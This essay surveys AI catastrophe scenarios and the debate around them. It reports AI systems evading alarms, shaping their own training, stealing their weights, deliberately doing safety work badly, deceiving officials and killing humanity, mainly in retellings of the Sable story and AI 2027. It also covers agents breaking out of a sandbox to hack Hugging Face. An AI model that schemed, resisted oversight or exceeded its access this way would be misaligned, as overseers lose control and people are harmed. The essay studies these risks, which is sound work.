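Robots that kill on command could be used for genocide, the attempt to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The killers have to identify the group's members, find them and kill them. In Rwanda, identity cards that listed ethnicity helped militias choose victims at roadblocks. Cameras, phone records and face recognition could identify victims much faster, and drones could kill them. A small group might also commit genocide this way, because autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even make, as Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR. Killing millions of people would be a catastrophe, and the destruction of a people can't be undone, but it would not be an existential catastrophe for humanity unless it led to one.

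A dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe without a massacre if it covered the world and never ended. Dictatorships have ended mainly because regime insiders turned on the ruler. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. Loyal machines would protect a ruler best against insiders.

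In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a regime's goals after its ruler dies. The regime could store exact copies of an AI system that understands those goals, use it to judge every successor's decisions, and replace any copy that changed. They think such an institution could last for millions of years. The argument holds only if the AI reliably keeps its aims and no outside force can overthrow the regime. Existing dictatorships offer little evidence about either condition.

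Extinction is much harder to reach by this route because people who give orders normally want to survive them. It would also take a vast number of weapons. If one drone in ten killed someone, killing eight billion people would take 80 billion drones. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, and at that rate buying 80 billion would take nearly 18,000 years. Automated factories could produce them far faster, but someone would still have to want everyone dead, including themselves. A war between powers armed with robots could kill more people than either side intended, especially if it turned nuclear.

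### Supply lines, jamming and rival states

Robot armies need electricity, ammunition, spare parts and repairs, and people provide nearly all of this today. Mechanics could go on strike, and foreign suppliers could stop sending chips. Strikes and embargoes would matter less in a coup that lasted a few days, because the robots could use supplies already in the depots. Embargoes can also be evaded. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia had an American company's computing module despite US export controls. The dependence on people would matter much more in a permanent dictatorship, which couldn't rely on stockpiles. Its ruler would have to force people to keep working, as dictators do now, or own machines that could mine, manufacture and repair everything. A humanoid that needs help getting up is far from able to run a mine, and workers would keep some bargaining power until machines could do all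 this work.

Opponents might also jam the machines. Weapons that find their own targets are less vulnerable to jamming, but AI can't yet fully replace the operator, according to УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026). A ruler who gave up the radio link would also be unable to recall the weapons. Hacking could be more effective, since one flaw might disable every robot running the same software, whereas human soldiers don't all fail at once. But plotters with the strongest AI might also have the best defenses.

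If human plotters relied on AI and replaced the people who could check its work, a misaligned system might keep the power for itself. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but not one who trusted the system or was desperate.

Rival states are the best reason to doubt that one dictator could rule the world. They could arm the opposition, attack the regime or develop faster than it. But foreign governments rarely overthrow dictators, and nuclear weapons make an invasion even less likely, so rivals might contain a robot-backed regime without ending it. A worldwide dictatorship would require either a lead large enough to defeat or disarm every other nuclear power, or an agreement among several dictators to leave one another alone. Rivalry also makes a seizure of power within one country more likely, because a government that fears another country's robot army has less time to check whom its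 own robots will obey.

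## AI that takes control and removes humans

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of decisive resources against human wishes. Unlike a dictator with a robot army, who still wants subjects to rule, these systems might have no use for people. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the book, think that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI and expect everyone to die as a result.

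### How training could produce a motive

An "aim" in this argument is only a result that a system's actions tend to bring about. A chess program aims at checkmate in this sense without feeling anything.

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting up to trillions of numbers until it does well on tasks they grade. They don't write its aims directly, and different aims can earn the same grade. If a developer rewards an AI accountant whenever the books balance, an accountant that aims for accurate books gets full marks, and so does one that aims only for matching totals. But when a receipt goes missing, the second one invents a replacement. OpenAI has already caught a model hacking its grading system during training.

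*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by a team of forecasters, describes how an AI's goals could drift during training. A model first learns to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Further training then rewards it for finishing long, difficult tasks. It may stretch the meaning of "honest" until a convenient phrase no longer counts as a lie. It may also come to value information and computing power for their own sake. At first it gathers them to help its users, but working through that reason each time takes computation, so training gradually removes the reason and leaves the habit. Something similar happens to people who save for retirement and then can't bring themselves to spend the money.

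Very different goals require the same means, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. A system needs computing power and electricity to prove theorems, cure diseases or win at chess, and it can't do any of these after someone switches it off or retrains it to do something else. It therefore has a reason to avoid both, even without a survival instinct. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of the AI are indifferent to shutdown, which happens to them every day, but the collective protects itself because it gets more done if it continues to exist.

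A misaligned system that understood its position would behave well for as long as people could still correct it, so good behavior from a weak system is poor evidence of how a more capable one would behave. Grey and Segerie call it a "treacherous turn" when a system appears aligned in training and reveals other priorities once it is capable enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a contest with superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human. Nobody can predict its moves, but it's easy to predict that it will win. The comparison captures the gap in skill but leaves out the difference in starting position. A good player can beat Stockfish if the program starts without its queen and a few other pieces, and an AI would similarly start without land, an army or hands. The argument therefore needs an account of how an AI would use its intelligence to gain physical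 control.

An AI that had gained control would have two reasons to remove people. They could switch it off or build a rival, and they occupy land and use energy that it could use itself. Neither reason requires hatred. Bostrom's paper clip AI leaves people nowhere to live because it turns the planet into factories. In 2003 he advised people to be "careful about what we wish for", according to Claims Journal. In the newer version of the argument, the dangerous aim is a by-product of training and can arise without a foolish wish.

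This last step is weaker than the others, because sparing people might take very few resources. Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build solar panels in space could leave the planet alone and give up almost no energy. It would still have to value people slightly to accept even that small loss, and it would need to stop them from building a rival. Such an AI might keep humanity alive but powerless, so the argument supports permanent disempowerment more firmly than extinction.

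AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a page on a research wiki, rates this as the most suggestive argument for extinction by AI, "though not watertight". It adds that the burden of proof is high because destroying everything is very implausible. Every step of the argument also has to hold. In a made-up example with four steps, the conclusion is 66% likely if each step is 90% likely given the earlier ones, and 6% likely if each is 50% likely.

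### Sable, an AI that escapes

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with a story, retold in SuperSummary's study guide to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company named Galvanic has just trained Sable, a model that reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs it overnight for 16 hours on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when the book came out. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate, in a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a person would need at least 14,000 years to think as many thoughts as Sable does in that time.

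Galvanic has trained its models not to plan an escape and has alarms that detect such plans. During the night, Sable develops a way of thinking that the alarms don't recognize. It has no internet connection, so it uses its own training to get out. Galvanic will reinforce whatever thoughts led to correct answers, so while solving a few of the problems, Sable repeats the thoughts it wants future versions to have. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back to avoid attention.

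Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and its copies start to cooperate. They steal the file that contains the model and run it secretly on 2,000 chips, which they obtain by theft, fraud or blackmail. They earn money as remote freelancers, befriend lonely people, bribe scientists and sabotage rival AI companies. But they can't reach some military laboratories, which might build a competitor, so Sable has to weaken humanity without losing the people who maintain its computers.

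Sable's solution is a virus that lets it choose whom to save. A scientist in San Francisco makes the virus, believing it will cure diseases. Infected people seem to have a cold, and about a month later they develop 12 kinds of cancer. Only AI can design personal cures fast enough, so governments and companies devote every suitable chip in the world to running the smaller version of Sable. After six months, 10% of humanity has died. Nobody resists automation anymore, and factories build androids to fill the empty jobs. The cancers return, and more androids appear as more people die.

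Three years after its escape, Sable learns to redesign itself without changing its aims and rapidly becomes superintelligent. It builds molecular machines and then fusion reactors, whose waste heat boils the oceans. The book suggests Sable probably kills the last people deliberately, but they might instead die as a side effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of their story as a prediction and expect the real route to be different. This makes the story hard to refute, because blocking one route doesn't count against it. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers proposals for better security by describing other routes. If people locked down the internet and the laboratories that make DNA, a superintelligence could found a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory. But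 Sable, the story's AI, is not superintelligent for most of the story. Good security might stop it during the three years when it can't even redesign itself.

### The "race" ending of AI 2027

The AI in *AI 2027* gains power without escaping, because its owners keep giving it more responsibility. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of AI to build the next. By October 2027, its researchers suspect that the latest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging their safety work. Adding random noise to the model improves its results on some alignment tasks, which suggests it had been doing them badly on purpose. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model. In an alternative ending that branches off at this vote, OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control.

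In the race ending, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 gains control mainly by being useful. It gives officials better advice than anyone else can, lobbies very well and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In this ending, December 2027 is probably the last month when humans could have kept control.

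In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same claim about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up economic zones where AI directs the construction of robot factories. A peace deal in 2029 replaces the two AIs with a shared successor, but the real compromise is between the AIs, not the governments. People lose their jobs but live in luxury on a basic income. In mid-2030, the AI wants the land people occupy, so it releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect nearly everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

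In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the forecasters wanted AI 2027 to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, knowing that a vaguer story is more likely to come true. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation.

Tighter computer security would hamper Sable but hardly affect Agent-5, which gets its access from people with the authority to grant it. To stop Agent-5, the committee would have to give up a lead over China based on inconclusive evidence.

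Both stories also assume that people can't read the AI's reasoning. In *AI 2027*, models stop writing their thoughts in English and instead pass long lists of numbers back to themselves, which could carry over a thousand times more information per step. The forecasters accept that if models still reasoned in mostly faithful English at that stage, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be more optimistic. AI in Context, which made a 40-minute video of the Sable story, had its version of Sable reason in words because it wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a disaster. The change makes Sable more realistic but also gives Galvanic a better chance of catching it.

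### What the robots are for

Germs do nearly all of the killing in *AI 2027* and start the killing in the Sable story. Robots mostly build, mine and repair. According to a short summary of *AI 2027*, the AI releases its bioweapon only after the factories have built enough robots.

An AI that killed everyone too early would soon stop running. Data centers need electricity, and power stations need fuel, inspections and spare parts. Chips wear out, and making new ones takes thousands of specialized suppliers. Because it depends on people for this work, Sable kills them slowly and replaces them as they die, while the AI in *AI 2027* waits to kill them until it no longer needs them.

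In the scenario, factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If output then doubled every year, they would make about 32 million more by mid-2030. Working day and night, those robots could put in as many hours as about 130 million people working 40-hour weeks. The world has more than 3.5 billion workers, but a large share of them feed, house, teach or care for other people, which an AI on its own wouldn't need. Nobody knows whether the equivalent of 130 million workers would be enough to run the mines, chip factories and power grids.

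An AI wouldn't have to wait for robots if its aims were short-term or if it misjudged how much it needed people. It might kill people with a pathogen and then stop working when the power grid failed. It also wouldn't need robots if it could make the molecular machines in the Sable story, which build themselves from common elements in the air, but that technology is far more speculative than a robot factory. Robots could also help in the attack by doing laboratory work without questioning it.

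An AI that plans ahead would need people until robots could do their work, so robots matter much more as workers than as killers. This need explains the delay between takeover and extinction. In *AI 2027*, humans lose control around the end of 2027 and die two and a half years later. The humanoids that Foundation tested in Ukraine in 2026 couldn't carry heavy loads, so an independent robot economy looks distant at the present pace. The forecasters expect superintelligence to design much better robots very quickly, so their timetable depends on how soon superintelligence arrives.

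### AI that builds better AI

The forecasters expect superintelligence soon mainly because of recursive self-improvement. Suppose each generation of AI does research *s* times as fast as the last, but the next improvement takes *d* times as much work because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Each generation then takes *d*/*s* times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if *s* is greater than *d* and slows down if it is smaller.

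If research speed doubles and the work grows by half, *d*/*s* is 0.75. A 12-month first generation would be followed by one of 9 months, then one of just under 7. Even an endless series would last only 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months. If the work triples instead, each generation takes 50% longer than the last and progress slows.

Even rapid AI progress would reach physical limits. *AI 2027* gives the example of research at 100 times its normal speed. The cost of training a model of a given ability might then halve every 3.65 days, but progress would level off after perhaps only five to ten halvings.

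Faster coding also speeds up only part of the work. If researchers spend half their time coding and half choosing ideas and waiting for experiments, instant coding can at most double their pace. The same kind of bottleneck comes up in a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. *AI 2027* also allows for it. In that scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times as fast, but its research on algorithms speeds up only fourfold.

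The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

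DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit in a Financial Times interview published on November 29, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both accounts could be right if the effect grew after October, or if AI helped the lab release models more often without making each one a bigger advance. The October figures are older, but they show a measured trend, which is better evidence than an executive's remark.

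METR found a clearer acceleration at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed employees and studied internal data. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, and they guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

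The main measurement is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

A single doubling of speed isn't yet an explosion, because progress could continue at the new pace without getting any faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, so there was no sign that *d* was overtaking *s* in the formula. But this evidence covers only one year at one company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*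 (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave this estimate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27. Erdil also put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that produces AI better than any human expert, at about 20%. That is high for someone on the cautious side of the debate, since 2029 was only about two years away. The two estimates are compatible because a person can expect slow progress and still take a sudden acceleration seriously.

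### How the AI 2027 forecasters revised their dates

The title *AI 2027* misled many readers. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. They have since moved their forecasts both earlier and later, and have used different milestones.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
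|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely year 2027; medians from 2028 to 2035 |
| Before April 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Same | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human ones | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Same | Likely in 2027, according to all the forecasters |

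The programmer forecasts come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier.

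METR's study then changed the forecasters' minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, which the forecasters urgently want companies to do.

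The new dates deserve some caution. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. They aren't sure why the model failed, and the public can't see the key evidence in the study that influenced them most. Also, their forecast is for the automation of research, which a company could achieve in 2027 without a takeover if its systems pursued the aims it intended or if people caught the ones that didn't.

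### A takeover of the internet

In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might within months be able to take over the internet with a botnet. This would be a much earlier stage than the removal of humans. According to Claims Journal, the attack could reach electrical grids, water supplies and transportation.

This would be a serious disaster, but it falls far short of extinction. A botnet runs on other people's computers, which their owners can disconnect or wipe. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows machines from 2008 onward, and defenders contained it but never removed it completely. A swarm of capable agents could adapt to such defenses in ways Conficker couldn't. But the agents would still depend on electricity and repairs from the society they were attacking, and a long blackout would shut down many of their machines.

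Sable spreads through company networks early in its story, but it still needs a pandemic, a robot workforce and the ability to redesign itself before the last people die. Controlling the internet would help an AI with some of this by providing money and making its copies hard to delete, but it would also expose the AI. Sable and Agent-5 both succeed because most people don't realize a takeover is under way. A visible seizure of the internet would give governments a strong reason to shut down data centers while people still ran them.

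## The case that these scenarios are unrealistic or misleading

Critics reject the disaster scenarios for different reasons. Some expect AI to change society as slowly as electricity did, which would leave time to correct what goes wrong. Others say machines have no drives and therefore no reason to attack anyone. Some suspect that AI companies benefit from frightening people, and some complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The last two objections concern the debate rather than the likelihood of a catastrophe, and could be correct even if the danger is real.

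### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" allows for enormous effects.

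Their argument depends on the steps between a laboratory result and a changed society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organizations then change how they work. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide talk named after the essay, gives an example from programming. Language models were the invention and the AI code editor was the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and software may later become extremely personalized. A better model speeds up the invention but doesn't make a hospital or a court change its procedures any faster.

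AI progresses most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where errors could kill people, while AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human at chess within hours by playing against itself. In medicine, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

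If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the two-year collapse in Citrini's memo is very unlikely. But slow change doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. Against that danger, they argue that people and organizations will stay in charge and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk of AI takeover depends on an AI's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. However intelligent the AI is, people can limit that power by restricting its access, auditing it before use and monitoring it afterwards. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth until further measurements resolved the matter.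 They don't regard nuclear war as speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it expects the most aggressive users of AI to set the pace, not cautious institutions. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. This shows how quickly people try AI, but a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has not put it in charge of the patient's care.

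Their better point is that a takeover doesn't depend on hospitals adopting AI. In *AI 2027* the adopters that matter most are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, so most of Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits on adoption wouldn't slow them down.

The forecasters also object to giving speculative risks a low priority. In early March 2020, the prediction that Covid would spread around the world rested on unproven assumptions, but preparing for it would have been wise. Narayanan and Kapoor answer such arguments by saying that estimates of AI risk have no solid basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model. That is a good reason to distrust an estimate close to zero as well as one such as 10%.

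### What they make of self-improving AI

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) extended their argument to self-improving AI in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, in laws, institutions and the need for real-world testing, so an AI can't remove them by redesigning its own software.

By July 2026 the claim was explicitly conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He also said "We're not AI skeptics" and compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution. *AI 2027* forecasts such a break, so much of the disagreement is now about whether it will happen.

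In September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing. Narayanan warned against treating it as evidence of an intelligence explosion. People can delegate a task to AI without fully automating it, and they can automate many tasks without speeding up research progress. The highest level on Anthropic's scale, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%.

His main evidence comes from software. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. He expects the same pattern in other office work, with AI doing whatever people can define as a task and people doing the essential work in between that is hard to define.

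Anthropic's own figures partly support him. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that most of the extra code doesn't lead to extra progress. Even so, a doubling is a large change, and it is evidence against the view that AI would make no difference to the pace of AI research.

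Narayanan also grants that people could lose control if AI ran the whole process of building its successor. He would rather regulators target that process than the amount of computing power a company uses. He thus accepts the mechanism in *AI 2027* as a possible danger but disputes how near it is and how far it would go.

Other critics think the companies can't get that far. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. Newport thinks larger language models won't be nearly enough and calls self-improvement a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. An expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all".

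An idea's age doesn't show whether it is right. Newport's better argument is that superintelligence requires several major discoveries that haven't been made yet. But this would keep superintelligence far away only if AI were of little use in making those discoveries, which is harder to assume now than in 2025 because of the acceleration at Anthropic.

### Attackers don't have to wait

Slow adoption doesn't protect against people who want to do harm, because a criminal group doesn't need a regulator's approval or staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor say so themselves in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them that AI was affecting jobs slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action.

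Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could keep powerful AI out of attackers' hands for long, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They rely instead on defense, as part of an approach they call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. For years, free programs have searched software for flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best. Against biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies.

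Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the transition to be smooth. Schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defenses and face real risk, and the two admit that US policy on resilience has been underwhelming. Their reassurance therefore depends on governments doing work they have mostly not done. The argument is also more convincing for attacks that a country can recover from than for a pandemic, which could kill many people before better defenses arrived.

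### Whether a machine needs a motive

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, disagrees with their fears about AI. He has long argued that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate. People compete for status because their ancestors evolved in groups where status brought food and mates. AI didn't evolve under those conditions, so in LeCun's view a very intelligent system could serve people without wanting power over them.

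The objection that people wrongly imagine AI with human emotions works well against films in which robots rebel out of resentment, but less well against Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover argument, which requires only that electricity, computing power and continued operation help with almost any task. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, agrees with the objection but adds that living things can survive without wanting to. Bacteria, for example, become resistant to antibiotics without fearing death. A system that changed its own code to compete for resources might come to preserve itself in a similar way.

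LeCun's comments on a real incident also weaken the no-drives argument. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. His explanation doesn't involve malice, but OpenAI hadn't asked for an attack on another company. If software without drives can attack outsiders while doing a task, a lack of drives doesn't make it safe.

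The incident supports the skeptics in other ways. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-school and stoppable. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cited observers who called it the first real-world loss of control over an AI, but noted that the immediate consequences were limited. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a machine learning pioneer, said that the incident was mainly bad engineering and that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

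LeCun expects good engineering to be enough to make AI safe. At an event in Seoul in October (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*), he said that with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule humanity.

Engineers made jets safe partly by investigating crashes. The same method could work for AI if small accidents come first and reveal the faults that would cause large ones. This approach would fail if a misaligned system behaved well until it was too powerful to stop. The Hugging Face incident fits LeCun's expectation of early, survivable accidents, but one visible failure doesn't prove that every dangerous system would fail visibly.

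LeCun also said in Seoul that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. These exceptions weaken his argument, because much of AI research consists of mathematics and software.

### Whether fear helps the companies

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments were "sci-fi". He said the arguments tempt AI companies because they help recruit "certain types of folks", according to Claims Journal. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) sees a political benefit for companies that present superintelligence as inevitable, because they can also present themselves as the only ones able to keep people safe from it.

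Jordan also suspects a financial motive. A publicly traded company that misses its quarterly targets has to explain why, and saving humanity would be a convenient excuse. He calls the companies' requests for a slowdown "theater" and thinks they want to control how governments regulate them.

LeCun, who is just as skeptical about extinction, thinks the warnings harm the industry. He told Forlini they were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He and Guerrero-Saade could both be right, since a message that attracts idealistic researchers may frighten customers and voters.

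Official reactions to the Hugging Face attack suggest that a company that advertises by making its AI look dangerous risks being investigated. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were making inquiries. But Nguyen and colleagues also describe how the language of AI danger can help a company. If investigators call the agents "rogue", they may study the model's behavior instead of the managers' decisions about how to run the test, which could give the company a defense. This argument is more persuasive than the general charge that talk of AI danger is marketing, because it identifies who would benefit and how.

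Some people who give these warnings have little to gain from a company's success. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Bengio has spent his career mainly in universities. Coxon gave up his job. Jordan replies that people who resign from these companies already own stock options. But if the public believed the warnings and governments halted development, those options could lose much of their value, which gives the people who own them a reason to keep quiet.

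Forlini also cites a Financial Times report that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun calls such fears paranoia. Staff who sought counseling probably believe what they are saying, but they could still be wrong.

Critics can have interests too. LeCun runs a company, AMI Labs, and argues that the world needs an entirely new kind of AI system. This doesn't prove him wrong, just as Amodei's shares don't prove Amodei wrong. A motive is a reason to give less weight to someone's word, so it matters most when nobody else can check the evidence, as with the material Anthropic removed from METR's study. It matters much less when outsiders can examine the argument or experiment themselves.

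### Whether doom crowds out present harms

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses large risks, cites it as an example of critics who want to set the issue aside. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the September debate, as they seemed to do at least once a year. Present harms include biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. Some writers would add the abuse of power by people. Feffer (2026), in *Is AI About to Destroy Humanity?*, takes warnings about AI seriously but asks whether President Trump is the greater worry.

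Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's current problems. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split equally between Britain and the United States, and the third 4,800 in the United States.

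Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

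The table shows how existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings. A dash means that Hoes and Gilardi report no such result for that experiment.

| What participants rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
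| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. That concern rose in the first experiment and fell by 0.42 points in the second. The fall is the only sign of distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Even after reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

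These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few frightening articles make readers forget about bias or deepfakes. They are less informative about the effects of months of coverage, or about the effects on institutions. Survey participants can worry more about everything at once, but parliaments have limited time and research funds have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, also concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

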